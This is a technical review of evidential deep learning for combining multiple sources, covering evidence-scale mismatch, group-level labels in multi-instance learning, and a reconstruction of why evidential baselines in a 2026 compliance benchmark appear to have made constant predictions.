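Under addition and averaging, the audit outweighs the letter only when the audit's values are large. Dempster's rule and multiplication are much less sensitive to the audit's scale because a nearly balanced source changes the odds only slightly at either scale. They are more sensitive to the scale of a one-sided source such as the letter. If the letter's values were 0 and 100, its odds against compliance under multiplication would rise from 11:1 to 101:1.

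Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in an April 2026 paper and traced it to differences in the data, such as noise and level of detail, and differences between the networks. In a small demonstration, they gave the same features to two networks that differed only in depth, and the networks produced different evidence values and uncertainties.

They also prove that a larger scale lowers u even when the proportions stay the same. For the audit, u is 0.02 at the larger scale and 0.17 at the smaller one. This follows from the definition of u and doesn't show that training leaves the scale unconstrained. The stronger reason to expect a mismatch is that Zhang and colleagues train without a penalty, so evidence can keep growing until training stops. Giving every source the same penalty weight would help, but a clear source and an ambiguous one would then have the same ideal total evidence,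 so that total couldn't show which to trust.

*Enhancing multiview classification reliability with adaptive rejection*, from a separate group, also reports that the size of the uncertainty varies between sources within one dataset. *Enhancing Testing Time Robustness for Trusted Multi View Classification in the Wild* (2025) adds that this size depends on how well training has optimised each model. Scales can also differ between classes. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior* that networks tend to assign too much evidence to classes with more training data.

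### What joint training corrects

Zhang and colleagues describe the networks as independently trained, but this is only partly true of the methods they criticise. Han and colleagues, for example, also compute a loss on the combined output, which connects the scales of all the sources.

For example, adding the evidence from the audit and the letter gives "not compliant" a probability of 51/112, or 0.455. If companies with these outputs turn out to be non-compliant more often than that, reducing the audit's values lowers the average logarithmic loss. Joint training can therefore reduce the evidence from a source whose values are too large. But it does so only on average over the training data, and the loss on each separate source may counteract the reduction.

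The correction is incomplete in practice. On four datasets, Zhang and colleagues examined jointly trained networks that used Dempster's rule or averaging. Predictions with the same uncertainty had clearly different accuracies depending on their source.

### Removing or learning the scale

A scale-invariant rule gives the same result if all of one source's evidence values are multiplied by a constant. *Beyond Magnitude: Scale-Invariant Evidential Fusion for Multi-View Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims for this property. The simplest such rule converts each source's evidence to proportions and averages them. The audit contributes 0.6 and 0.4 and the letter 0 and 1, so "not compliant" gets 0.7 at either scale. However, a nearly blank page with evidence of 0.01 for one class would then count as much as a long audit with evidence of 100, even though the reason for using evidence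 values was to show that difference.

*Beyond Equal Views: Strength-Adaptive Evidential Multi-View Learning* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the size of the evidence. According to Wang and colleagues, it adjusts each source's contribution according to the strength of its evidence. *Uncertainty-Guided View-Strength-Aware Feature Utilization for Multi-View Classification* (Lv, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for each source's strength, but at the level of features, and then weights the sources by their uncertainty.

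In the method by Zhang and colleagues, a router sets the weights, rather than the separate networks. It does this by converting all sources to features of the same length and comparing them with one another. One loss term discourages the router from relying on too few networks, and another encourages the networks to learn different features.

The raw evidence values still enter the weighted average. The router has to give the letter more than twice the audit's weight for the letter to prevail over the audit's larger scale. It can learn to do this during training, but its input is the features rather than the evidence values, so it wouldn't adjust the weights if someone later multiplied one network's output by ten.

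Zhang and colleagues also prove that weights computed only from the separate outputs can't be optimal if the best weights depend on how the sources relate. They assume that the loss is strongly convex in the weights, so any move away from the best weights increases the loss. This assumption fails when two sources are copies, because shifting weight between identical outputs doesn't change the loss. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained router finds the best weights.

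### Accuracy with the router

Zhang and colleagues compared the router with 15 earlier methods on 14 datasets, using five random splits of each. The router had the highest accuracy, or tied for the highest, on ten datasets. The table shows accuracy (%) on five of the 14, including two where another method was more accurate.

| Dataset | Dempster's rule | Dempster's rule with joined source | Best earlier method | Router |
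|---|---|---|---|---|
| LandUse (aerial images) | 61.0 | 65.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| NUS (30,000 images) | 44.7 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| WebKB (203 web pages) | 82.4 | 82.9 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| Animal | 87.5 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Leaves | 96.1 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The lead on WebKB is about one page in a test set of 41. On NUS, most of the improvement over plain Dempster's rule also appears when a joined source is added to that rule, so it may come from a network that takes all the sources as input rather than from better weights. The largest clear gain was on MVoxCeleb, one of two bigger datasets tested separately, where accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 73.6% for Dempster's rule with the joined source. The gain on the other, YouTubeFace, was only 0.9 points.

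A more direct test kept the same evidence outputs and replaced only the router. One version weighted the networks by their raw uncertainty, another calibrated the uncertainties first, and a third normalised each network's evidence strength. Over six datasets, the router was 0.91 points more accurate on average than the best of these. Zhang and colleagues attribute this small gain mainly to weights learned from all the sources together. The gain doesn't measure the harm from mismatched scales, which would require comparing the raw version with the normalised one.

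The ablations don't settle the matter either. Removing the two extra loss terms and the comparison between sources, one at a time, lowered performance by no more than about 1.5 points in each case. No ablation removed the network that receives all the sources.

### Rescaled sources

Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the data at test time, multiplying each source's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99. They then repeated the test with a second set of factors. The table gives the accuracy (%) without rescaling, then with each set of factors.

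| Dataset | Dempster's rule | *Beyond Equal Views* | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| LandUse | 61.0 → 52.8, 56.9 | 74.1 → 49.3, 52.8 | 80.5 → 64.0, 65.2 |
| Scene15 | 75.8 → 68.8, 71.2 | 79.7 → 69.8, 73.4 | 82.9 → 71.4, 75.0 |
| PIE | 91.3 → 88.7, 81.9 | 95.9 → 93.9, 84.8 | 97.9 → 96.1, 91.7 |
| WebKB | 82.4 → 82.1, 79.7 | 84.9 → 81.3, 78.9 | 88.3 → 86.2, 87.0 |

The router had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten settings tested, which also included Caltech101. But on LandUse and Scene15 it lost more accuracy after rescaling than Dempster's rule did, so part of its remaining advantage comes from its higher starting accuracy. The test also changes each network's input, which can distort the class proportions as well as the scale.

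### How much the scale problem matters

The case for the router is stronger on calibration. Its ECE averaged 18.2% over eight datasets, compared with 26.5% for *Beyond Equal Views*, the best earlier method. The router was still badly underconfident on data with many classes, such as PIE and Leaves.

A one-point gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because results vary between studies. Wang and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the router, tested some of the same methods on Scene15 with the same proportions of training and test data and the same five random seeds. *Beyond Equal Views* scored 58.9% in their tests but 79.7% in the April paper, and Dempster's rule scored 66.4% in their tests but 75.8% in the April paper. Each paper's new method scored about 82% or 83%. Differences in tuning or implementation may therefore change the baseline scores by far more than the 0.91 points the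 router gained.

The mismatch in scale follows from the method, because the loss on a single source does not set a unit for its evidence. When networks also learn from their combined output, the measured drop in accuracy is small. The risk should be greater when a developer combines networks that different teams trained separately, because no shared loss has adjusted their scales to match.

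## Labels that belong to a group of sources and not to each one

The 2018 loss requires a correct class for every input, but a ruling on whether Company X complies applies to its whole file. To train a network on single documents, a developer can copy the company's label to each one. A filing submitted on time by a company that broke the rules is then labeled "not compliant". Alege attributes one evidential baseline's failure to this kind of label noise. Whether copied labels cause harm depends on how the documents relate to the answer.

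### Weak hints with a copied label

In the earlier example, 600 compliant companies and 300 non-compliant ones file on time, so a network trained on these filings should give "compliant" a probability of two thirds. The other third of the labels are correct for the companies, even though they look wrong for the filings. The Bayesian product formula takes this probability, P(group label | source), from each source. Combining two thirds for the filing with two thirds for strong internal controls gives the correct 0.8.

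Evidential training can distort these probabilities because its penalty pulls them towards equality. With the target that Shen and colleagues derived, α_k = 1 + η_k/λ, a penalty weight of λ = 1 changes a probability of two thirds to 0.556. Combining five independent documents that each have this probability then gives 0.753 instead of the correct 0.970. With λ = 0.01, each document's probability is 0.663 and the combined probability is 0.967. The labels are the same in both cases, so the error comes from the penalty.

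Copying labels also gives long files more weight. Suppose half the companies are compliant, but the non-compliant ones have twice as many documents on average. Only a third of the training documents are then labeled "compliant", so the ideal output for an uninformative document is one third. Multiplying ten such outputs and normalizing gives "compliant" a probability of 0.001. To avoid this, the developer has to divide each output by the class shares among documents, and then multiply once by the class shares among companies.

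### An answer that exists only in the combination

Now suppose that a company complies if the revenue on its tax return matches the deposits on its bank statement, and that the four possible files are equally common.

| Declared revenue (millions) | Deposits (millions) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Compliant |
| 14 | 14 | Compliant |
| 10 | 14 | Not compliant |
| 14 | 10 | Not compliant |

This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which no single source gives any information about the answer. Half of the returns that declare 10 million come from compliant companies, and so do half of those that declare 14 million. The same is true of the bank statements. Networks trained on single documents should therefore output 0.5 every time, so late combination cannot recover the answer from their outputs.

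Training the networks on the combined output doesn't solve the problem for the four rules compared earlier. With two classes, each rule reduces a source to one number, positive if it favours "compliant" and negative if it doesn't, and the sign of the sum decides the class. Let r be the number for the return and b the number for the bank statement. Classifying all four files correctly would require

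r(10) + b(10) > 0 and r(14) + b(14) > 0

r(10) + b(14) < 0 and r(14) + b(10) < 0

Adding the two conditions in each line gives the same total, r(10) + r(14) + b(10) + b(14), which can't be both positive and negative. These rules can therefore get at most three of the four files right, whatever evidence values the networks output.

Early combination does not have this limit. A network that receives both figures needs only two ReLU units to compare them, one for revenue minus deposits and one for deposits minus revenue. Their sum is 0 when the figures match and 4 when they don't, and the next layer can turn this sum into evidence of 20 for the right class.

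The uncertainty mass can be low even when late combination fails in this way. With plenty of training data and no penalty, each single-document network could output Dirichlet parameters of (200, 200). Adding their evidence gives (399, 399) and an uncertainty mass of 0.0025. The combined output then gives compliance a probability of 0.5 with almost no uncertainty, although the two figures together determine the answer.

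Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, prove a similar limit for a different rule. They study language-model agents that condense past conversations into short stored memories, and verifiers that check whether the conversations support each memory. Suppose a verifier scores each passage separately and accepts a memory only if the highest score passes a threshold. If two passages support the memory together but neither does alone, both scores can stay below the threshold, and the verifier then rejects a valid memory.

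The proposition applies to any verifier of this kind, evidential or not, but not to one that scores passages together. Liu and Zhao tested language models, not evidential networks. Memories that needed several passages jointly were common in their data. They made up 25 of the 107 memories that the cited passages supported in one collection of conversations, and 14 of 94 in another.

Taking the maximum is stricter than the rules for combining Dirichlet outputs. If three independent passages each justify a probability of 0.6, starting from equal odds, multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.77, while the maximum stays at 0.6. Multiplication can therefore lead to accepting a claim that many weak hints support, but the combined odds don't change if no passage changes them on its own.

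### When one positive source is enough

Multi-instance learning studies labels that belong to a group of sources, calling the group a "bag" and each source an "instance". It is mainly used on images of tissue slides, which are so large that researchers cut them into thousands of patches. A pathologist may label a slide as containing a tumour without marking where the tumour is.

Most methods assume that a group is positive if and only if at least one of its sources is positive. If negative is 0 and positive is 1, the group label is the maximum of the source labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies this assumption to reasoning steps when only the outcome is labeled.

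Under this assumption, copying a slide's label to all its patches labels the patches of a normal slide correctly but can mislabel nearly every patch of a tumour slide. Suppose half the slides contain a tumour, which covers 10% of the patches in each. A network trained with copied labels should output a tumour probability of 0.47 for a normal patch, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.47. This is the correct probability that the slide contains a tumour, but a pathologist who wants to know about the patch itself needs the probability that the patch contains tumour, which is 0.

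Small errors also add up when there are many patches. Slides in CAMELYON16, a common dataset, have 11,753 patches on average. If the patches are combined by multiplication, an error of 0.001 in each patch's log-odds, always in the same direction, would change the slide's odds by a factor of more than 100,000.

Many networks therefore merge the patches before they classify. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) calls this embedding aggregation (early combination) and contrasts it with prediction aggregation (late combination). A popular version of embedding aggregation learns an attention weight for each patch and classifies the weighted average of the patches' features. Researchers often also treat the attention weights as predictions about individual patches.

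### An evidential network for groups and sources

*Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (Liu and Ji, 2024) introduces MIREL, a method in which a network outputs one Dirichlet distribution for the group and one for each source. For the group, an encoder f turns each source into features, a pooling step merges them, and a classifier g produces the scores. The exponential function turns the scores into evidence values.

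For a single source x, they skip the pooling step and apply the same classifier directly:

T(x) = g(f(x))

They justify this with a thought experiment. A group made up of copies of x has the same label as x, because the maximum of identical labels is that label. If the pooling step takes a mean, a maximum or an attention-weighted average, the pooled features of the copies are f(x), the same as for x alone. A classifier that is right about every possible group must therefore be right about each source on its own.

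This argument depends on the assumption about labels. In the tax example, two copies of one figure always match, so the same reasoning would classify every document as "compliant". The argument also requires a classifier that is correct even on groups made up of copies, and the training data may contain no such groups. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) reports that the five models behind most deep multi-instance research failed simple tests of whether they follow the assumptions about labels, so high accuracy on ordinary groups does not guarantee that the argument applies.

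Liu and Ji recognise part of this problem. The classifier g trains on pooled features, so the features of one source may look unfamiliar to it and get too much uncertainty. They add a small network r that learns a correction, the residual:

R(x) = T(x) + r(f(x))

To train R without source labels, they label each source in a negative group as negative, since all of them must be. In a positive group, they weight each source's evidence by T's probability that the source is positive, then compare the weighted average with the positive label.

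Suppose a tumour slide has three patches. One has evidence of 10 for "tumour" and the other two have 8 each for "normal". If T gives them weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the average evidence is 9 for "tumour" and 0.8 for "normal", so the probability of "tumour" is 0.85. The loss is low, and the two normal patches can keep their evidence for "normal". Equal weights would give a probability of 0.41 and push both normal patches towards "tumour". But the method works only if T can already pick out the right patch.

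Liu and Ji also argue that their loss for positive groups is a tighter upper bound on the loss that true source labels would give. They prove that this loss is the lowest of three candidates, provided the loss is convex and T ranks the sources well. The proof doesn't compare any of the three with the loss under true labels, and they acknowledge that the loss they use isn't convex.

### Results on digits and tissue slides

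The first test used 500 groups of about ten handwritten digits for training and 1,000 for testing. A group was labelled positive if it contained a 9. The table shows how well each method classified single digits. The last two columns give each method's AUROC for identifying its own mistakes and for detecting unfamiliar images of clothing.

| Network | Prediction for a single digit | Accuracy (%) | Own mistakes | Clothing |
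|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Attention weight | 75.0 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary | T(x) | 87.0 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Evidential | Attention weight | 75.5 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Evidential | T(x) | 85.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| MIREL | R(x) | 87.7 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Replacing the attention weights with T(x) accounts for most of the improvement in the first two columns of results, even in an ordinary network. Evidential training and the residual help more with clothing. For whole groups, accuracy was about 96% for every method in the table, and the AUROC for detecting groups of clothing was 0.83 for the ordinary network and 0.93 for MIREL.

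The second test used CAMELYON16, which has 270 slides for training and 129 for testing. The task is to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, and slides of prostate cancer serve as unfamiliar inputs. In Liu and Ji's main comparison, MIREL has a large lead on single patches, but most of the other methods are paired with attention weights. An appendix pairs the same methods with T(x) instead. The table shows the average of two AUROCs, one for detecting a model's own mistakes and one for detecting prostate patches.

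| Method | Attention weights | T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Evidential network | 0.39 | 0.80 |

MIREL's residual estimator scored 0.73, below all three methods with T(x). On real slides, T(x) was therefore the most useful part of the work, though it is also the simplest and doesn't require evidential learning. MIREL's patch accuracy of 97.8% isn't informative, since about 97.7% of the patches are normal and labeling every patch normal would score almost the same.

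On whole slides, MIREL raised the AUROC for detecting prostate cancer from 0.42 to 0.83 but lowered the AUROC for identifying its own mistakes from 0.72 to 0.62. A test with groups of CIFAR-10 photographs, where a group was positive if it contained a truck, showed the same trade-off. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.66 to 0.89, while the AUROC for identifying its own mistakes fell from 0.86 to 0.78.

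The truck experiment also links group labels to stalled training. Without Pandey and Yu's regulariser, the AUROC for house numbers averaged only 0.69 and varied widely between runs. Training the single-source part was also unstable when it could change the deeper image encoder, so Liu and Ji kept the encoder fixed during that step. They suspect the weak training signal fades before it reaches the early layers. They didn't measure calibration error, so the results don't show whether the evidence values have a sensible scale.

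### Pseudo-labels and attention weights

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *E2-MIL*, handled the missing patch labels differently, by deriving provisional labels from attention maps and training an evidential patch classifier on them. They left out patches where the classifier was uncertain, treating the provisional labels there as unreliable. They report that, across three datasets of cancer subtypes, the method improved on the best earlier results by an average of 4.3% in AUROC and 7.6% in accuracy on single patches.

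Filtering by uncertainty should remove labels that contradict the general pattern, but not consistent mistakes in the attention map. One step also relies on tumours being large, because it splits a slide at random into smaller groups and gives each group the slide's label, which is wrong for any group that contains no tumour.

Attention weights can be poor guides to what supports a diagnosis. *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) found that keeping only the selected patches lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by 0.078, while removing those patches barely changed the prediction. In *ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026), a network that distinguishes two types of lung cancer needed about eight patches on average to reach a probability of 0.90 for the right class. We can't tell from the count alone whether those patches are separate weak hints or parts of a joint pattern.

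The later method *SGPMIL* (2025) estimates uncertainty differently, using Gaussian processes to replace each attention score with a distribution. *Learning from Majority Label* (2025) changes the group label to the most common class in the group. Liu and Ji's argument about copies would still apply to such labels, but their training step would not, because a group with a negative majority can contain positive sources.

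### Claims and retrieved documents

Fact-checking systems face the same choice between early and late combination. In the FEVER dataset, Thorne and colleagues recorded which Wikipedia sentences were needed to support or refute each claim that had a verdict, so researchers can check whether a system relies on the right ones. *GEAR* (2019) describes two of the top three systems from the first FEVER competition. One combined late, labelling each pair of claim and sentence separately and then merging the labels. The other combined early, using attention to merge its internal representations before making a prediction. Late combination can do well on FEVER because most claims don't require several sentences, so a system can score well overall and still fail on the claims that do.

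Researchers have also applied evidential learning to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question from documents found by a search. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) collects candidate answers from the retrieved passages and gives each passage a Dirichlet distribution over them. If a passage is irrelevant, its distribution leaves belief unassigned instead of assigning it to an extra answer called "unknown". This makes contradictions between passages visible. But if two passages support an answer only when read together, neither passage's distribution contains evidence for that answer, so combining the distributions can't produce any.

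*ERA* (2026) gives the language model the question and the retrieved documents as a single input. One evidential output layer uses the resulting internal state, and a second uses the question alone, which separates support in the documents from the model's prior knowledge. Because the documents are processed together, the first layer can in principle use a connection between them.

A model that reads all the sources together can wrongly combine separate facts. In one conversation that Liu and Zhao examined, a woman hoped to start a sports academy and, separately, described her friends as supportive. The stored memory was that she was already building the academy with their support. In a controlled test, the language model Qwen3-30B rejected only 8.6% of such plausible but unsupported combinations when the facts were spread over several passages. In a related test, replacing the plausible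 passages with irrelevant ones cut its acceptance of the same false memories from 88% to 10%. An evidential network that reads a whole file would probably need training examples in which the documents look related but don't support the conclusion.

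## The 2026 test in which two evidential baselines failed

Alege tested two ways of using an evidential network on company files like the one in the opening example. Combining the documents before the prediction classified 43.0% of the companies correctly, and combining separate predictions afterwards classified 28.1% correctly. Averaging the predictions of a non-evidential network gave 95.6%. Alege concludes that a method designed for single inputs fails when a task has several sources. Judging by the published scores, the problem may be simpler, because an evidential baseline appears to have given every input the same answer in 15 of 16 results.

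### How Latent Posterior Factors combines documents

The evidential networks are baselines for a new method, Latent Posterior Factors (LPF), which first processes each document separately:

1. A pretrained language model turns the document into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A variational autoencoder (VAE) converts the embedding into a normal distribution over 64 hidden features. A wide distribution means that the document is hard to interpret.
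3. LPF draws several samples from this distribution. A decoder turns each sample into class probabilities, and LPF averages them.
4. The document gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower if the distribution is wide.

The main version, LPF-SPN, combines the results with a sum-product network, a structure for exact probability calculations. The companion paper by Alege (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Latent Posterior Factors*, gives the rule as

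P(y | sources) ∝ Π_i Φ_i(y)^(w_i)

where Φ_i(y) is the probability of class y from document i and w_i is the document's weight. With every weight at 1, this is the rule that multiplies class probabilities. With weights of 0.5, two documents that each justify a probability of 0.8 also give 0.8 together, as if there were only one document.

LPF therefore avoids the limit of evidence addition, under which weak sources never combine into strong support for a class. Repeated sources are still a problem, because the first assumption Alege lists for the theory is that the sources are independent given the true class.

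A second version, LPF-Learned, averages the documents' hidden features with learned weights and decodes the average once.

### The companies and the baselines

Alege generated 900 company records, covering 300 companies in each of three years, with five documents per record. The task is to classify compliance as low, medium or high. Training uses 630 records, validation 135 and testing 135. Six more synthetic domains have the same structure: grant applications, construction projects, loans, diagnoses, lawsuits and chemical syntheses. The eighth domain is FEVER, which has 1,800 test claims to check against Wikipedia.

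The first evidential baseline, EDL-Aggregated, averages the embeddings of the five documents and passes the average to one evidential network. The second, EDL-Individual, trains on single documents, each with its company's label, and merges the resulting Dirichlet parameters at prediction time. Both train for 30 epochs.

The table shows the results for the 135 test companies. VAE-Only uses the same trained VAE as LPF but averages its predictions. BERT is a language model that reads all five documents as one text, and R-GCN is a network that works on graphs. Macro-F1 is a second measure of classification quality, defined below.

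| System | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPF-SPN | 97.8 | 0.972 | 1.4 |
| BERT | 97.0 | 0.952 | 3.2 |
| VAE-Only | 95.6 | 0.948 | 9.6 |
| LPF-Learned | 91.1 | 0.905 | 6.6 |
| EDL-Aggregated | 43.0 | 0.440 | 21.4 |
| EDL-Individual | 28.1 | 0.146 | 18.6 |
| R-GCN | 15.6 | 0.090 | 17.8 |

LPF-SPN classified three more companies correctly than plain averaging did, 132 against 129. The task also seems easy, since four general-purpose language models with no training on it scored between 94% and 98% on a sample of 50 companies. EDL-Individual and R-GCN did worse than random guessing, which would average 33% with three classes.

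### Alege's explanation and the controls

Alege attributes the failure of EDL-Individual mainly to label noise from copying a company's label to each document. The network also trains on single documents but has to judge whole files, and companies with more documents dominate its training. EDL-Aggregated fails, according to Alege, because averaging the embeddings destroys information about contradictions and differences in quality. Alege adds that 630 training companies are few for a method first tested on datasets of 50,000 or more images.

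Most of these handicaps apply equally to LPF. Its VAE also trains on single documents with the company's label, and its encoder has the same hidden layer sizes as the evidential networks. The VAE reached an average validation accuracy of about 86% after 9 to 20 epochs of training, so the copied labels were not too noisy to learn from. With only one document per company, LPF-SPN still classified 79.3% of companies correctly.

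VAE-Only and LPF-SPN also have the same mismatch between training and prediction, because both train on single documents and combine them only at prediction time. No company could dominate the training by having more documents, because every company in this dataset has five.

EDL-Aggregated doesn't have these problems. The code averages the five embeddings first, so the network receives one input with one correct label, as Sensoy and colleagues intended when they designed the method. The averaging could still remove important information, although LPF-Learned also averages its documents, using learned weights on hidden features, and it reached 91.1%. The comparison doesn't include the direct control, an ordinary softmax network trained on the same averaged embeddings.

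A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation either. FEVER has 145,000 training claims, and both evidential baselines scored only 50.2% on it.

### A test for constant predictions

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a network that makes many different mistakes from one that always gives the same answer. Macro-F1 can help. The F1 score of one class is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the cases of that class that the network found, FP the cases it wrongly put in the class, and FN the cases it missed. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the classes. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size.

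Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for every input and is right with accuracy a. For the class it always predicts, TP is a share a of the cases, FP is 1 − a and FN is 0, so F1 is 2a/(1 + a). The other classes have an F1 of 0. With three classes,

macro-F1 = 2a / (3(1 + a))

EDL-Individual appears to have answered "high" for every company in the compliance task. Its accuracy was 0.281, and 38 of the 135 companies, or 28.1%, were in the "high" class. A network that always answered "high" would have a macro-F1 of 0.146 and a weighted F1 of 2a²/(1 + a), where a is its accuracy, or 0.124. Both match the published scores.

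The formula also reproduces the macro-F1 of both evidential baselines in all seven other domains, so the first match is probably not a coincidence. The next table gives accuracy and macro-F1, followed by the class whose size matches the accuracy. Alege doesn't report class sizes for the grant applications.

| Domain | EDL-Aggregated | Constant answer | EDL-Individual | Constant answer | Most common class |
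|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 0.407, 0.193 | 55 of 135 cases | 0.407, 0.193 | 55 of 135 cases | Not given |
| Construction | 0.363, 0.178 | Moderate risk (49) | 0.356, 0.175 | Low risk (48) | Moderate risk (49) |
| Loans | 0.437, 0.203 | Medium risk (59) | 0.333, 0.167 | Low risk (45) | Medium risk (59) |
| Diagnoses | 0.267, 0.140 | Mild (36) | 0.267, 0.140 | Mild (36) | Moderate (80) |
| Lawsuits | 0.326, 0.164 | Plaintiff favoured (44) | 0.289, 0.149 | Neutral (39) | Defendant favoured (52) |
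| Syntheses | 0.481, 0.217 | Possibly viable (65) | 0.481, 0.217 | Possibly viable (65) | Possibly viable (65) |
| FEVER | 0.502, 0.223 | Supported (about 900 of 1,800) | 0.502, 0.223 | Supported (about 900) | Supported (about 900) |

A training or coding fault could explain the baselines' predictions, but label noise doesn't. If the labels were pure noise, a properly trained network would learn only how common each class is and predict the most common one. For the diagnoses, that class is "moderate", which would give an accuracy of 59%, but both baselines predicted "mild" and got 27%. Neither baseline predicted the most common outcome for the lawsuits either.

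### A graph network with the same symptom

R-GCN isn't an evidential method, but its scores also fit a constant predictor in all eight domains. On the compliance task, its average negative log probability for the correct class is 1.099, which is log 3, the value for a network that gives each of three classes a probability of one third.

In every domain where Alege prints the class sizes, the number of cases R-GCN classifies correctly is within a few of the size of the first class listed, such as low compliance, low construction risk or mild illness. The evaluation code therefore seems to choose the first class when all three probabilities are equal.

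R-GCN's published running time is 0.001 milliseconds per company, less than the 0.003 milliseconds of the "oracle", a baseline that only looks up the correct answer. A graph network can hardly process five documents that quickly. A fallback that returns equal probabilities, for example when a software library is missing, would explain both the speed and the scores. If so, at least one baseline failed for reasons unrelated to its method.

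### What EDL-Individual output for every company

On the compliance task, EDL-Individual had a mean confidence of 0.468 with a standard deviation of 0.000. The network gave every company the same probabilities, which were unequal across the three classes. Alege describes this as a uniform distribution, but a uniform distribution over three classes would give a confidence of 0.333.

The other published scores and the class sizes are enough to calculate those probabilities. R-GCN and EDL-Individual each gave every company the same answer, so the number each got right is the size of one class. R-GCN got 21 right and EDL-Individual got 38, which leaves 76 companies in the remaining class. The printed confusion matrices, which count how often each true class received each prediction, show 27 companies in "low", 70 in "medium" and 38 in "high", but the sizes in the matrices don't fit the published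 macro-F1 scores. Moving six correctly classified companies from "low" to "medium" in three of the matrices removes the mismatch.

| System | Macro-F1 from printed matrix | After moving six companies | Published macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-Only | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| BERT | 0.959 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| LPF-Learned | 0.907 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

Sizes of 21, 76 and 38 are therefore probably the true ones. EDL-Individual's average negative log-probability was 1.870. With a probability of 0.468 for "high", only one split of the rest gives that value:

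| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 21 | 76 | 38 |
| Probability from EDL-Individual | 0.467 | 0.065 | 0.468 |

These probabilities give the published Brier score of 0.320, averaged over the classes. They also match the published ECE to within rounding.

The network gave the most common class a probability of only 0.065 and split the rest evenly between the other two. Its score of 1.870 was worse than the 1.099 it would have received for equal probabilities. A lack of evidence does not explain this prediction, because with a prior of 1 per class, a probability of 0.065 requires a strength S of at least 15.4, which limits the uncertainty mass to about 0.2.

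The same pattern seems to appear elsewhere. If a model always gives the same answer with the same confidence, its ECE is the absolute difference between that confidence and its accuracy, so accuracy and ECE together leave only one or two possible values for the confidence.

| Domain | EDL-Aggregated confidence | EDL-Individual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 0.34 or 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Construction | 0.34 or 0.39 | 0.50 |
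| Loans | 0.34 or 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Lawsuits | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| FEVER | 0.34 or 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Syntheses | 0.37 or 0.59 | 0.34 or 0.63 |

EDL-Individual's confidence is about one half in five domains, which would happen if two classes shared nearly all the evidence equally. The result on grant applications supports this reading, because the average negative log-probability there was 5.936. A Dirichlet distribution with a prior of 1 per class can score that badly only if S is at least 378, so the network must have output a great deal of evidence for wrong classes. An upper limit on evidence values could create such ties if two classes both reached it, but confirming this would require checking the code.

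On FEVER, EDL-Individual has the lowest ECE of all the systems tested, at 0.1%, compared with 1.2% for LPF-SPN. This is a coincidence, because EDL-Individual was about 50% confident in one answer and that answer was correct for half the claims.

EDL-Aggregated seems to have the opposite fault. A confidence of 0.34 is possible in five domains and is the only possible value for the lawsuits. At that confidence, the class probabilities are nearly equal. Under the usual prior, this means either almost no evidence, which stalled training produces, or evidence spread evenly over the classes.

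### Rebuilding the one exception

EDL-Aggregated's result on the compliance task is the only one that couldn't have come from a model that always predicts the same class. It had an accuracy of 0.430, a macro-F1 of 0.440 and a weighted F1 of 0.326. A model that always predicts the same class would have a macro-F1 of 0.200 at that accuracy.

The confusion matrix that Alege prints for this network can't be right. It contains 139 companies, although the test set has 135, and its caption says that the network predicted "low" for 74 of 70 medium companies. The matrix shows only 37 correct predictions, which would be an accuracy of 27%, not 43%.

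| True class | Printed: low | Printed: medium | Printed: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Medium | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 1 | 0 | 37 |

With class sizes of 21, 76 and 38, and a network that never answers "medium", only one matrix reproduces all three published scores.

| True class | Rebuilt: low | Rebuilt: medium | Rebuilt: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 74 | 0 | 2 |
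| High | 1 | 0 | 37 |

The accuracy is (21 + 37)/135, or 0.430. The F1 scores are 0.359 for "low", 0 for "medium" and 0.961 for "high". Their unweighted average is 0.440, and their average weighted by class size is 0.326. This matrix was calculated from published numbers rather than recorded from the network's output, but it agrees with the printed matrix in several places, including the 74 medium companies that the network classified as "low".

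On this reconstruction, the network correctly classified every low company and 37 of the 38 high ones. Nearly all its errors were medium companies classified as low.

The published confidence figures suggest why. EDL-Aggregated had a mean confidence of 0.601 and a standard deviation of 0.296. With three classes, confidence can't fall below one third, so the largest possible standard deviation for a mean of 0.601 is 0.327. The actual value is close to that maximum, so most predictions had a confidence near either one third or 1.

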